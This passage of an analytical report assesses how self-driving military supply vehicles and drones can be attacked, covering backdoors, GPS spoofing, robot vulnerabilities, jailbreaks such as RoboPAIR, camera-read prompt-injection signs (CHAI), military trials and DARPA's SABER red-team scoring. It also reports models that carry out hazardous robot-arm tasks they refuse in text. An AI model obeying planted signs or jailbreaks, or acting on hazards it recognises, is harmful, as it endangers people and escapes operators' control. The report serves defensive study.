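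Ordinary acceptance tests miss backdoors for the same reason that reliability tests miss a rare object by the trail. The trigger hardly affects the average:

test score = (1 − p) × normal score + p × score with the trigger

Here p is the share of test runs that include the trigger. If a vehicle completes 98% of normal runs but none with the trigger, and one run in 10,000 includes it, the expected score is 97.99%, and no tester would notice the difference from 98%. A red team can search for triggers but has to think of the right kind, and a team that examined only images and text would not have found the stones.

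Other studies suggest that backdoors need little poisoned data and can be hard to remove. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor for robot arms that requires poisoning only 1% of the training demonstrations. The backdoor in *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) largely survived retraining on clean data because the attacker had placed it in parts of the model that retraining changes little. That result comes from simulated robot arms, but if it holds for vehicles, an army could not rely on retraining to remove backdoors from an untrusted supplier's model.

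Most of this research was done in simulation, and much of it assumes that the attacker can control what the robot senses. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used printed patches to trigger a backdoor in a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The backdoor did not impair the robot's normal performance.

### A drone attack timed by flight state

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SSD*, describe an attack that feeds a drone false satellite positions and speeds, by radio or through malicious software on board, and adjusts the false data according to how the drone is flying. They call this a "backdoor" set off by the drone's own movement, but the name is misleading because the attack does not plant anything in a learned model.

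The attack targets the Kalman filter that combines the drone's satellite and inertial data. The filter's predictions are less accurate in turns than in straight flight. In the team's tests, the same false offset disturbed the position estimate more during a turn, and false speeds were harder to detect. The attack therefore falsifies position in steady flight and speed during manoeuvres. Unlike a real backdoor, it has no dormant period, so it also disturbs normal flight.

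The team tested it on three routes with the filter from PX4, an open-source autopilot, and with three detectors:

| Route | Average error, normal and attacked | Final error, normal and attacked | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 20 s | 0.95 m and 5.68 m | 1.80 m and 5.89 m | None |
| Spiral, 48 s | 1.31 m and 4.09 m | 1.78 m and 6.15 m | One detector, after 31 s |
| U-shaped, 71 s | 1.46 m and 5.38 m | 0.95 m and 10.47 m | None |

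An error of 10 metres could put a drone outside a small landing area. But Wang and colleagues infer the effect on missions from position errors rather than counting failed missions, and they report no test on a drone in flight. Their attacker must know the filter's settings and follow the drone's movements. They estimate that a common visual tracker would lose the drone more than 73% of the time after a minute of continuous tracking. As a defence, they suggest adjusting the weight the filter gives its sensors during flight, but they did not test this, and it could make normal positioning less accurate.

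### Published flaws in commercial robots

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of remotely operated four-legged robots, discusses several vulnerability disclosures, which report specific flaws in commercial products. One flaw, known as UniPwn, let an attacker break into robots from the Chinese company Unitree over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. The attack could then spread between robots. A separate disclosure in 2025 revealed that Unitree robots kept a permanent connection to the manufacturer's servers through a service called CloudSail. Someone could potentially have used this connection to reach a robot without its operator's knowledge.

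If every robot accepts the same credential, an enemy who captures one can try that credential on all the others. Sabouri describes credential flaws that affected whole fleets of Unitree robots, whereas Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own cryptographic key.

A disclosure is strong evidence that the version researchers examined had a flaw, but much weaker evidence that an enemy could use the flaw in the field. A Bluetooth attack has to start close to the robot, and an attacker cannot use the CloudSail connection if the robot has no internet access. The manufacturer may also have fixed the flaw, so an army needs to check the version it owns. A product with no disclosures is not necessarily safe, since outside researchers may never have had a chance to examine it.

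These flaws are in ordinary software rather than AI, but an intruder could use them to copy or alter a model. The consequences depend on the vehicle. Sabouri notes that a 50-millisecond communications delay can make a legged robot miss a step on stairs and fall, while a wheeled vehicle can stop. Direct evidence about legged robots is still scarce. Sabouri classified only 15 of about 130 sources as peer-reviewed work validated on four-legged robots, and 74 as peer-reviewed evidence from neighbouring fields.

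### Vehicles that take orders in words

Some robots use a language or vision-language model to turn an order into a plan. SABER excludes large generative models, but other researchers have attacked such robots in two main ways.

An attacker who can give a robot orders may try a jailbreak, a request worded to make the model ignore its safety rules. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes RoboPAIR, which automatically rewrites a request until the robot accepts it and can carry it out. RoboPAIR succeeded in 100% of attacks on a Clearpath Jackal ground vehicle, a Unitree Go2 and a self-driving model. The Jackal and the Go2 used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are now old. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) adds that such attacks take a lot of computing and need extensive access to the model. An enemy outside a supply vehicle would usually lack that access.

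The other approach needs no access to the vehicle, because the attacker puts an instruction where the camera will see it. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, chose the wording and colours of signs by computer and tested them on images that they had not used in the design:

| Task | GPT-4o, without and with sign | InternVL2.5, without and with sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0% and 71.4% | 21.9% and 52.2% |
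| Drone identifying a described car | 0% and 91.0% | 15.0% and 66.5% |
| Car choosing a driving action | 2.1% and 81.9% | 33.1% and 51.3% |
| Small robot car, printed sign beside an obstacle | 4.3% and 92.5% | 17.4% and 42.1% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the robot car, the researchers measured this on photographs from its camera, so the figures are rates of wrong decisions, not of collisions. The attacker could query the model and knew its written instructions but not its internal structure.

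In the landing task with GPT-4o, a sign with poorly chosen words succeeded only 6.3% of the time, even with optimised colours. Well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 25.5% of the time, and the full method 72.8%. GPT-4o sometimes detected that the robot car might collide with something but still followed the sign. Burbano and colleagues attribute the higher success against GPT-4o on new images to its better ability to read text. Newer models may be less likely to follow such instructions, but improved reading alone won't protect them.

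*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested three simple defences on robot arms: adding a warning to the model's instructions, checking its answer in a second stage, and masking text in the image. All three substantially reduced the attacks' success, though the reduction varied by model. Masking text could be dangerous on a military vehicle, which might need to read a sign that marks a minefield.

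Recent models also recognise fewer dangers when they control a robot than when they answer questions. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models hazardous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the written requests, but only 19% when they controlled a simulated robot arm by choosing where its grippers should go. Six of the models controlled a real robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. When models went ahead with the burner task on the real robot, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models named these hazards in writing.

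Only 12 of the 214 refusals on the real robot came after the task had begun, which suggests that the models seldom checked for danger again once they had started. On a supply route, a hazard may appear long after the vehicle has accepted its order. The experiment used robot arms and almost no deceptive wording, so it doesn't measure how often an enemy could misdirect a vehicle. Still, it gives an army good reason not to rely on a model's refusals as its main safeguard.

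A separate program can check the plan instead. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to turn written safety rules into formal logic for the current scene and tests the robot's plan against the resulting rules. This makes the check less dependent on the model that wrote the plan. But if the robot misidentifies an object or relies on a false sign, the description of the scene will be wrong, and a dangerous plan may still pass.

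## Military trials and exercises

Most of the experiments described so far tested one sensor or model at a time. Military trials use complete vehicles on training grounds, so they could show whether an attack on a sensor would make a vehicle fail its mission, but few have tested this. In most trials and exercises, soldiers give the vehicles a job, such as carrying supplies, to learn whether they are useful. Success at that job is only weak evidence that a vehicle would withstand deception.

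How much an event can show about attacks depends on whether an opponent took part, whether that opponent could attack the AI, and whether anyone counted the failures. The organisers may have counted failures privately, but none of the public accounts of these events includes a failure rate. The answers to the other two questions vary:

| Event | Purpose | Opponent | Attacks on the vehicles' sensing or AI |
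|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS trial, England, April 2023 | Sharing AI models between allies | None clearly described | None clearly described |
| TORVICE, South Australia, September to October 2023 | Finding weaknesses in self-driving vehicles | Australian scientists | Electronic, laser and positioning attacks |
| Joint Readiness Training Center, Louisiana, March 2026 | Supply and reconnaissance | Opposing troops | None reported |
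| UNEX drills, Lithuania, April to May 2026 | Casualty evacuation | None described | None reported |
| Ivy Mass, Colorado, May 2026 | Testing a command network | Army red team | None reported; the target was the network |
| Operation Jailbreak, May to August 2026 | Connecting different firms' systems | None | None |
| GroundBreaker 1, North Dakota, planned for October 2026 | Choosing vehicles for further development | None in the plan | None in the plan |

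### The AUKUS trials

Australia, Britain and the United States held their first joint AI trial under AUKUS, their security partnership, at Upavon Airfield in southern England. The partners' machines operated as a swarm to detect and track military targets. Savage (2023) lists the Viking, a British UGV, among the equipment. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2023), the trial was the first in which the partners retrained AI models during flight and ran shared models on one another's drones.

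These abilities help drones adapt quickly, but if an adversary has poisoned one partner's training data, the exchange could spread the resulting error to two other armed forces. The department's announcement does not mention any test of this risk or any attack on the drones.

The partners did attack the vehicles in the next trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE), which ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. Savage (2024) reports that Britain supplied two Vikings and the United States supplied a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with self-driving software from the US Army. The Viking can carry up to 750 kilograms, and its intended uses include delivering supplies to forward troops.

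At TORVICE, however, the unarmed vehicles represented self-driving missile launchers and UGVs on related missions, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024). A British government announcement, *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, adds that they carried out many missions, such as route reconnaissance. None of these accounts mentions supply or casualty evacuation, but a vehicle that scouts a route faces many of the same navigation problems as one that carries a load along it.

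Australian scientists attacked the British and US vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers, and interference with position, navigation and timing. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) says the trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and keep their network connection. It probably helped that the attackers came from a different country than the vehicles, because this gave them less reason to protect the vehicles' reputation.

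The three governments published the trial's aims, the general types of attack and approving remarks by officials. They released no failure rates. Their announcements also omit the number of missions, the strength of the attacks and how much the attackers knew about the software. They mention lasers but do not specify the type of laser attack. A laser can dazzle a camera or feed false points to a LiDAR, and these cause different errors.

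To judge the attacks, we would also need to know how the vehicles did without them. Suppose a vehicle fails 8 of 20 missions under attack and 2 of 20 on the same course when nobody is attacking it:

effect of the attack = 8/20 − 2/20 = 30 percentage points

Without the undisturbed runs for comparison, a reader might attribute all eight failures to the attack. The cause of each failure also matters because a lost radio link and a spoofed sensor need different fixes.

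All the attacks that the governments describe fall under electronic warfare in DARPA's classification. The governments' accounts don't mention misleading objects beside the route, poisoned training data or altered models. TORVICE is good evidence that armies can stage attacks on self-driving vehicles in the field, but the public record doesn't show how well the vehicles withstood the attacks.

It is also unclear how much red teaming took place at the earlier trial. Kimberly Sablon, the US Department of Defense's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, said the partners had "performed rigorous red teaming" during "this exercise". She had just mentioned both TORVICE and the April event and could have meant either.

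No later AUKUS trial appears to have attacked self-driving ground vehicles in this way, at least in public. The partners tested drones together at a US exercise in 2024. The British announcement, *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, briefly mentions testing ways to protect armoured vehicles from electronic, laser and GPS attacks but gives no results. At an exercise in Australia in 2025, the partners used AI on air, land and sea vehicles to help detect and delay an amphibious landing, but the Australian Department of Defence describes no attack on the vehicles' sensing.

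In March 2026 the partners took drones to Salisbury Plain in England. Soldiers launched up to six at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises, to search woodland for targets, and retrained the models as the missions went on. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) describes near-continuous rain and a final series of assessed missions, but mentions no opponent and gives no scores. In the same account, Colonel Jake Penley, who directs an Australian office for robotic systems, says autonomous systems are "no longer experimental" and are becoming central to land forces, especially in contested environments. The published results of these trials are too limited to support his claim about contested environments.

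### Supply runs at the Joint Readiness Training Center

The best-documented supply runs took place in March 2026 at the Joint Readiness Training Center, a US Army exercise area in Louisiana where visiting units fight a resident opposing force. A brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division used four ULTRA vehicles, each able to carry 1,000 pounds, from Overland AI, which later won the Marine Corps production contract.

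After a night parachute drop, soldiers normally drive around to gather the cargo bundles dropped with them. Lieutenant Colonel Peter Van Howe told Axios that the autonomous vehicles had "cut our resupply on the drop zone by half" (*Inside the 82nd Airborne's machine-fueled fight*, 2026). Overland AI claims more broadly, in a press release carried by ASDNews, that the vehicles cut distribution times by about 50%.

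These claims could differ considerably. Suppose gathering the cargo takes two hours and delivering it to the troops takes another four. If the vehicles halve only the gathering:

total time = 1 + 4 = 5 hours, a saving of 1/6, or about 17%

The officer's statement is better evidence because Van Howe used the vehicles and doesn't sell them, but neither account gives the times the figure is based on.

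The mission most relevant to an army worried about attack was an 8-kilometre supply run to a sniper team, with opposing troops active in the area. According to the company, soldiers planned the run themselves and sent a second ULTRA as a decoy. The company does not say whether the opposing troops saw either vehicle or tried to deceive its sensors. It reports only one such run. If that was the only attempt, its success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%.

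The company also reports that three of the vehicles travelled 12 kilometres to help move the brigade's command post. It mentions no breakdowns, wrong turns or rescues by soldiers, but it has little reason to include them in a press release. Independent observers were also positive. Colonel Daniel Leard, the brigade's commander, told Axios that the vehicles were "legitimately getting where they need to go", and several other people said they had not yet seen one tip over. These remarks are encouraging about mobility, but the vehicles can fail without tipping over, and nobody reported how often an operator had to take control.

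Another brigade, from the 101st Airborne Division, used ground robots at the same centre in April. In a press briefing that Wright (2026) published as *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*, the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, calls the resident force the best of its kind in the world. The brigade's best-known use of robots was in a live-fire event at the end of the rotation, rather than against that force. Drones attacked simulated defences, and two UGVs then brought up explosive charges to clear mines and wire. Welch (2026), in *Preparing for the future fight*, reports that Bell judged the event a success because the machines did what the soldiers asked.

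The scenario also made the ground robots' task easier, because drones struck the enemy's jammers before the robots moved in. An exercise can therefore include a very capable opposing force while its robots work against targets that cannot interfere with them. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put 'steel' between soldiers and the breach* quotes Bell, who was cautious about relying on technology, as saying that soldiers "still have to be able to fight without it".

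ARX Robotics said its GEREON vehicles had shown their operational potential at Project Convergence-Capstone 6, the largest experiment so far in the US Army's modernisation campaign (Singsit, 2026, *ARX Robotics validates GEREON autonomous fleet in major US Army trials*).

### Casualty evacuation in Lithuania and tests for buyers

Casualty evacuation trials are rarer. From late April to the end of May 2026, US cavalry soldiers at Pabradė, Lithuania, practised evacuation with the UNEX, an electric, amphibious UGV based on Ukrainian requirements. The drills were part of Project Flytrap, an exercise that combines defences against drones with AI-enabled command networks and ground robots.

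TechRadar's *Addressing one of the most dangerous missions in ground combat* reports that the UNEX can cross obstacles up to a metre high, which is a specification, not a result of the drills. The article does not report how many casualties were moved, how long the journeys took or how the soldiers loaded a patient. Nichols had listed loading among the unsettled problems.

The UNEX had earlier won an Army competition in Germany, where the judges praised, among other things, how well soldiers could operate it from a distant control station. If the soldiers in Lithuania also steered it remotely, the drills tested its mobility and radio link much more than any learned perception. TechRadar says the usefulness of such robots may depend on whether they still work after an enemy disrupts communications and navigation. The drills would be much better evidence of whether the UNEX would keep working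 if someone had jammed its radio link while it carried a practice casualty, then timed the delay.

The US Department of Defense planned a broader comparison, GroundBreaker 1, for mid-October 2026 at Camp Grafton in North Dakota. Vendors could enter vehicles for several jobs, including supply transport and casualty evacuation. Desired features included autonomous obstacle avoidance and software that connects easily to military networks. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members would operate the vehicles in realistic field conditions and comment on their usability and effectiveness. Vendors that did well might then compete for a contract to develop prototypes.

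As of early December, no outcome appears to be public. The plan Harper describes does not include an opponent. This is a missed opportunity because a buyer has the most influence over a design before signing the contract.

The Army will next test supply robots in the cold at Camp Ripley, Minnesota, according to *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026). Snow-covered ground can have few landmarks for laser positioning, so even without an attack on the robots, the test may reveal weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

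### An exercise with real jamming

At the Ivy Mass exercise in May 2026, a US Army red team attacked the 4th Infantry Division's new command network for several weeks in the Colorado desert. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* reports that the red team had 11 cyber units and a dozen high-powered jammers. The red team actually jammed the division's equipment, whereas in many exercises an umpire only tells a unit that the enemy has jammed it.

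The red team did best when it jammed the network only partially. Soldiers who lost their connection completely suspected jamming and turned on equipment to detect it. When the connection got worse, they assumed their equipment was faulty and wasted time trying to repair it. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, said his soldiers were only moderately more experienced in electronic warfare than the troops they attacked, so a skilled enemy might do better.

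The target was the network, but the lesson probably also applies to self-driving vehicles. A vehicle that gradually slows down or drifts off course may appear to be struggling with the terrain. A red team should therefore try attacks that stay just below a defence's alarm threshold, as well as its strongest attack.

Domestic restrictions prevented the red team from jamming GPS, so other devices imitated the effect. Live jamming of any kind can disrupt civilian services and usually requires a lot of coordination with local and federal agencies. The U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* describes one alternative, a small device that fits into a vehicle's communications cable and imitates jamming without transmitting anything.

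Testers can use such a device to see how soldiers and software respond to a bad connection. Engineers could also feed false positions directly into a vehicle's navigation software, but a real attacker would first have to deceive the receiver, so this test might make the attack look easier than it is. A remote site such as Cultana may have the advantage of letting scientists test the whole attack, although the TORVICE announcements do not say whether the positioning attacks used live signals.

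### Operation Jailbreak

*US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (Ceder, 2026) describes Operation Jailbreak as an initiative in which the Army asked defence firms to break into one another's networks so that their autonomous machines could communicate. It ran from May to late August 2026 and included two major events. Its aim was interoperability rather than security testing, and its name does not refer to jailbreaks of language models.

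Systems from different makers could not exchange data, so soldiers in many command posts had to gather information by hand from eight or nine screens. The U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* (2026) reports that about 600 people and more than 50 companies took part in the first hackathon, at Fort Carson, Colorado, and opened the interfaces of more than 70 military systems. An interface here is the set of commands and data formats through which other software can use a system.

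The first event focused on air defence and stopping drones, but its rules will also affect supply vehicles. The U.S. Army warned in *Army and defense sector announce, 'Right to Integrate' hackathon sprint* that companies must expose their interfaces and documentation to join its network, and that this would be "especially true for autonomous systems".

The companies volunteered, sent engineers at their own expense and signed a statement supporting the work, even though it was described in the language of hacking. According to DefenseScoop's *Operation Jailbreak* (2026), companies had to be willing to open their own interfaces as the "ticket to entry", but they did not have to reveal how their products worked internally.

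At Fort Carson, the owner gave the other engineers access, whereas attackers in a security test try to get in without the owner's help, which shows the owner which protections fail. A successful connection therefore revealed no weakness, and a failed one might only have meant that the software was incompatible. After the final event, the Army said the work had proved that systems from different vendors could exchange data "seamlessly". Systems can be compatible in this way even if an intruder could also use the network.

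Connecting systems can make security testing more important. Suppose each of 74 systems has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would let an intruder into the shared network, and the flaws are independent:

chance of at least one such flaw = 1 − 0.99^74 = 0.52, or 52%

Real networks have internal barriers, so an intruder who enters through a radar would not necessarily reach a supply vehicle. A red team would still need to test those barriers, because a connection that lets a drone warn a vehicle about an obstacle might also let an intruder send a false warning. Well-documented interfaces would probably make both the tests easier to design and the systems easier for an intruder to understand.

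On 31 May the Army said it planned to harden the newly connected systems through rigorous testing at laboratories in Alabama and Maryland. Two days earlier, DefenseScoop had reported that some were already in use in the Middle East, and that the Army wanted to send most of the updates to its forces there within 30 days. The Army had reason to hurry because its troops faced drone attacks. But if soldiers received connected systems before the laboratories had finished testing, an enemy may have had the chance to probe the systems for weaknesses first.

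## The SABER programme's field exercises

Public accounts of military trials show that soldiers can use self-driving vehicles and that scientists can attack them in the field, but not how much an attack reduces a vehicle's performance. DARPA designed Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to measure that reduction, first on a ground vehicle and then on a drone. The agency announced the programme in January 2025 in a notice titled *Future Program* (2025), asked for bids that March, and awarded the first known contracts in February 2026.

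### Why laboratory results leave the risk unknown

DARPA officials accept in their call for bids that researchers have fooled AI models in many ways, but question whether an enemy could do so without a researcher's access to the model and control over its input. Researchers also usually attack one image or recording at a time, whereas on a battlefield the vehicle and its surroundings both move, the light and weather change, and the sensor processes each image before the model receives it.

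The camera experiments partly support DARPA's view that laboratory results are an upper bound, because the roof decals rarely worked from greater heights and the best umbrella patterns failed on commercial drones.

A laboratory result sets an upper limit on how well the same attack would work under worse conditions, but not on what an enemy could achieve by combining several methods or inventing a new one. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says that researchers have not fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks to do real harm. The total risk could therefore be lower or higher than the laboratory results suggest.

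In his presentation, Bastian contrasts this with the US military's testing of computer security, which has six phases. Testers define the requirements, work out how an attacker could get in, and look for weaknesses together with the system's developers. They then attack the system during development. Once the system is close to real use, they repeat the cooperative search and finish with a full adversarial assessment. Bastian said that for AI security the department carried out only the first three phases, and only in rudimentary form. He also found it had no suitable tools or attack procedures, no testing ground for combined physical and digital attacks, and no proper rules for certifying an AI red team.

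The TORVICE trial of 2023 had done little to fill this gap, at least in public, because the three governments described only electronic warfare and published no measured effects.

SABER's formal hypothesis is that a red team with the latest techniques and tools can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. This could be true whether the vehicles prove robust or fragile, so confirming it would not establish whether a particular vehicle is safe for an army to use.

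### The three teams

The programme has three teams:

- **Contractors** develop ways to attack AI. DARPA planned to hire several companies for this work, and one more to combine their methods into a single toolkit.
- **Blue teams** provide existing vehicles and drones, along with the computers that store their data and train their models.
- **A government team**, which may include staff from national laboratories and government-funded research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the results.

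The contractors and the government team make up the red team and share everything they develop. For example, one company might make a low-glare printing material. The toolkit could then calculate a pattern that suits the material, the terrain and the vehicle's cameras, and the government team would place it on the course.

The toolkit has to work when the red team knows little about its target, and work better as the team learns more. Bastian wants it to lead eventually to a software agent that recommends which attacks to try, given a description of the system. The agent could be the programme's most useful product, because an ordinary test office is unlikely to have specialists in printed patterns, radio attacks and network intrusion all on staff.

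The government team designs the exercise, attacks the vehicle and evaluates the outcome, so its roles conflict. Combining them makes the work easier to coordinate, but the team could, even unintentionally, choose a course that favours the attacks it has prepared. It could reduce this risk by fixing the routes and scoring rules before the contractors choose their attacks, or by asking outside observers to check the measurements.

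### Two exercises of nine months

Each exercise lasts nine months and contains four experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. Each experiment takes at least seven days. In month one the government team uses only existing methods, to establish a baseline. The contractors' new tools come into use from month three.

In the ground exercise, the blue team tries to drive a vehicle to a goal as fast as possible, over terrain that gets more difficult with each experiment. The red team tries to reduce the vehicle's average speed by corrupting its perception. The vehicle seems likely to come from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme. One bidder assumed that it would, and DARPA did not correct the assumption in its reply. The call for bids also told companies to budget for four trips to Seattle, home of the University of Washington, which had developed one of the RACER stacks.

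In the drone exercise, the aircraft flies a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control while the red team tries to make it fail. Bidders had to budget for four trips to West Point, New York, for these experiments.

The ground exercise resembles a supply run because the vehicle has to cross rough country to a set destination. The results could also apply to casualty evacuation, where slowing the vehicle can itself harm the patient. The drone exercise is less relevant because a supply drone has to choose a safe place to land and put down its load, which a reconnaissance or strike drone may not need to do during its mission.

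Both exercises include a working system for retraining the AI, so the red team can try to poison the training data. The gaps of two or three months between experiments should help the red team, because they give the blue team time to retrain on the poisoned data.

Bastian chose two very different machines in the hope that attacks developed on them would also work on new systems. He compared them on five characteristics: viewpoint, lighting, sensors, freedom of movement, and the directions from which the machine can approach an attack. Two options for each characteristic give 32 possible combinations, although not all are realistic. SABER tests two that differ in all five characteristics. If an attack works on the ground vehicle but not on the drone, the red team won't know which difference was responsible without further tests. A cargo helicopter with LiDAR and satellite positioning would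 move like the drone but have sensors like the ground vehicle's, so neither exercise would represent it well.

The number of runs also limits what a week can show. Suppose a drone makes 100 flights, 20 without an attack and 20 at each of the four levels of access. It succeeds on 18 of the undisturbed flights and on 12 of those at one level:

effect of the attack = 18/20 − 12/20 = 30 percentage points

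The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 55 points. The attack probably did some harm, but that harm could be minor or severe. Measuring the effect on average speed may take fewer runs, because each run gives a speed instead of only a success or a failure.

### Testing at different levels of access

DARPA requires the red team to gain its own access, but it also plans to test all four levels, from white box to hidden box, with different amounts of information for each. These are compatible if the red team normally has to break in but is given information in some tests to measure how much it helps.

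Comparing the levels could be one of the most useful parts of the programme. The following invented results are for a vehicle that averages 5 metres per second when nobody attacks it:

| Access level | Average speed under attack | Share of speed kept |
|---|---|---|
| White box | 2.0 m/s | 0.40 |
| Gray box | 3.0 m/s | 0.60 |
| Black box | 4.0 m/s | 0.80 |
| Hidden box | 4.75 m/s | 0.95 |

With results like these, an army should work hard to keep its model secret, for example by encrypting it so an enemy can't copy it from a captured vehicle. If the vehicle instead kept about 40% of its speed at every level, secrecy would offer little protection, and the army would need to change the vehicle or its software.

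If a red team does the white-box tests first, what it learns about the model will probably make its later hidden-box attacks better than those of a real enemy who had only watched the vehicle. Testers can avoid this by starting with the tests that give the red team the least information, or by using separate teams.

DARPA also plans to vary how easy the attacks are to detect. At Ivy Mass, soldiers mistook partial jamming for faulty equipment, which suggests that this could strongly affect the outcome. Both machines will have a human supervisor, and DARPA will judge the red team partly by its effect on that person's decisions. An obvious attack might make the supervisor take over at once, whereas a subtle one could slow the vehicle for an hour before anyone became suspicious.

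### How DARPA scores the red team

The programme's main measure is AI red team effectiveness, or R:

R = 1 ÷ (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C), with θP + θT + θC = 1

P is the share of normal performance that the system keeps under attack. For the ground vehicle, it is the average speed with the attack divided by the average speed without it. T is the time needed to create and deliver the attack, and C is the cost, including computing. The government team scales T and C to values between 0 and 1, using a method it will choose after the baseline experiment. The weights θP, θT and θC set the importance of each quantity. The red team wants all three quantities to be low, so a higher R means a more effective team.

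Suppose performance has a weight of 0.5, and time and cost have weights of 0.25 each. An attack slows the vehicle from 5 metres per second to 3, so P is 0.6. With T at 0.4 and C at 0.2:

R = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 1 ÷ 0.45 = 2.22

The red team then finds a faster and cheaper way to carry out the same attack, which lowers both T and C to 0.1:

R = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 1 ÷ 0.35 = 2.86

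The score rises by 29%, although the attack does no more harm to the vehicle than before.

R therefore measures how efficiently the red team causes harm. Time and cost belong in an assessment of the threat because an enemy has limited resources too. An attack that takes a laboratory a month to prepare will threaten fewer supply runs than one that a soldier can set up in ten minutes. But an army deciding whether to buy a vehicle also needs to know P, because a vehicle that lost 10% of its speed and one that lost 60% can have the same R.

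The scale also has an odd starting point. If the red team does nothing, the vehicle keeps all its speed and the attack takes no time or money:

R = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0) = 2.00

The original attack, which slowed the vehicle by 40%, scores only 11% more than a hypothetical idle team. An attack that slowed it by 20%, with the same T and C as the original, would score 1.82, which is lower than the idle team's score. The example shows that a percentage change in R does not correspond to an equal percentage change in danger.

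Giving the red team information can also distort the score. If officials supply the model for a white-box test, the red team avoids spending the time and money an enemy would need to steal it. Unless the testers added that time and money back, the score would overstate the attack's efficiency in war.

Bastian's presentation calls 1/R a substitute measure of operational security risk. In the example above, however, making the attack faster and cheaper lowers 1/R from 0.45 to 0.35, although it should increase the risk. R would therefore be the better indicator, and the presentation may contain a mistake.

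For the drone, the presentation divides the mission failure rate under attack by the normal success rate. Taken literally, this ratio increases as the attack improves, so a better attack would lower the red team's score. The call for bids avoids the problem by using the same performance measure with and without the attack. With this measure, a drone that normally completes 18 of 20 missions, but only 9 of 20 under attack, has a P of 0.45 ÷ 0.90 = 0.5.

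### What the targets require

DARPA expects R to rise above the month-one baseline by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine. The red team can reach these targets by doing more harm, by working faster and more cheaply, or by a mixture of the two. For the example with a baseline of 2.22, the table shows what each of the two pure strategies would require:

| Target | P needed if time and cost stay the same | T and C needed if P stays at 0.6 |
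|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.40 and 0.20 |
| 10% higher | 0.52 | 0.22 each |
| 20% higher | 0.45 | 0.15 each |
| 40% higher | 0.34 | 0.04 each |

A red team could meet the final target of a 40% improvement by doing more harm, which would cut the vehicle's speed to about a third of normal. It could also meet the target solely by saving time and money, which would leave the vehicle as fast under attack as it was in month one.

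The score can rise while the harm decreases. If P rises to 0.7 and both T and C fall to 0.05, R is 2.67, which meets the 20% target although the vehicle loses 30% of its speed instead of 40%.

DARPA says it combines the three quantities to find a range of workable attacks instead of a single best one. This is reasonable, because an army needs to know about both cheap attacks that do moderate harm and expensive ones that can stop a vehicle completely. But seeing this range requires the separate values of P, T and C for each attack.

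Reaching the targets also wouldn't prove that the new tools were responsible. By month nine the red team will have attacked the same kind of vehicle in three earlier experiments, so it may improve through practice alone. More difficult terrain could also make the vehicle easier to disrupt. DARPA will not pay for defences under SABER, but it will give the blue team feedback, which the team may use to fix weaknesses between experiments. The red team's score could then fall even though its tools had improved.

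The published plan compares later experiments with the baseline from month one. DARPA would get better evidence of what the tools contribute if it had a second team attack the same vehicle on the same course in month nine, using only the older methods, and compared the two teams' results.

Average speed can also understate the harm an attack does. An attack that hides a ditch may not slow the vehicle until it falls in. If the testers average speed only up to the crash, the most destructive attack could appear to have had no effect. They would need to count the time lost after the crash, or report collisions and failed journeys separately.

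### What the exercises leave out

SABER's limits keep a two-year programme manageable, but they also limit what an army could conclude if its vehicle performed well:

| Outside SABER's scope | What a good result would leave untested |
|---|---|
| Generative models | Vehicles that turn orders in words into plans, or might obey an enemy's sign |
| Cyber attacks on command nodes | False destinations or orders sent to a vehicle |
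| Direct attacks on steering and other controls | Whether an intruder could take over a vehicle without deceiving its AI |
| Building defences | Whether a proposed remedy works, and how much it slows the vehicle |
| Attack techniques classified above Secret | Some of the methods that a well-equipped enemy might use |

DARPA also told bidders to assume that the machines would operate independently, though it left open experiments with groups. Without group experiments, the exercises won't show whether an error in one vehicle can spread through a convoy that shares maps.

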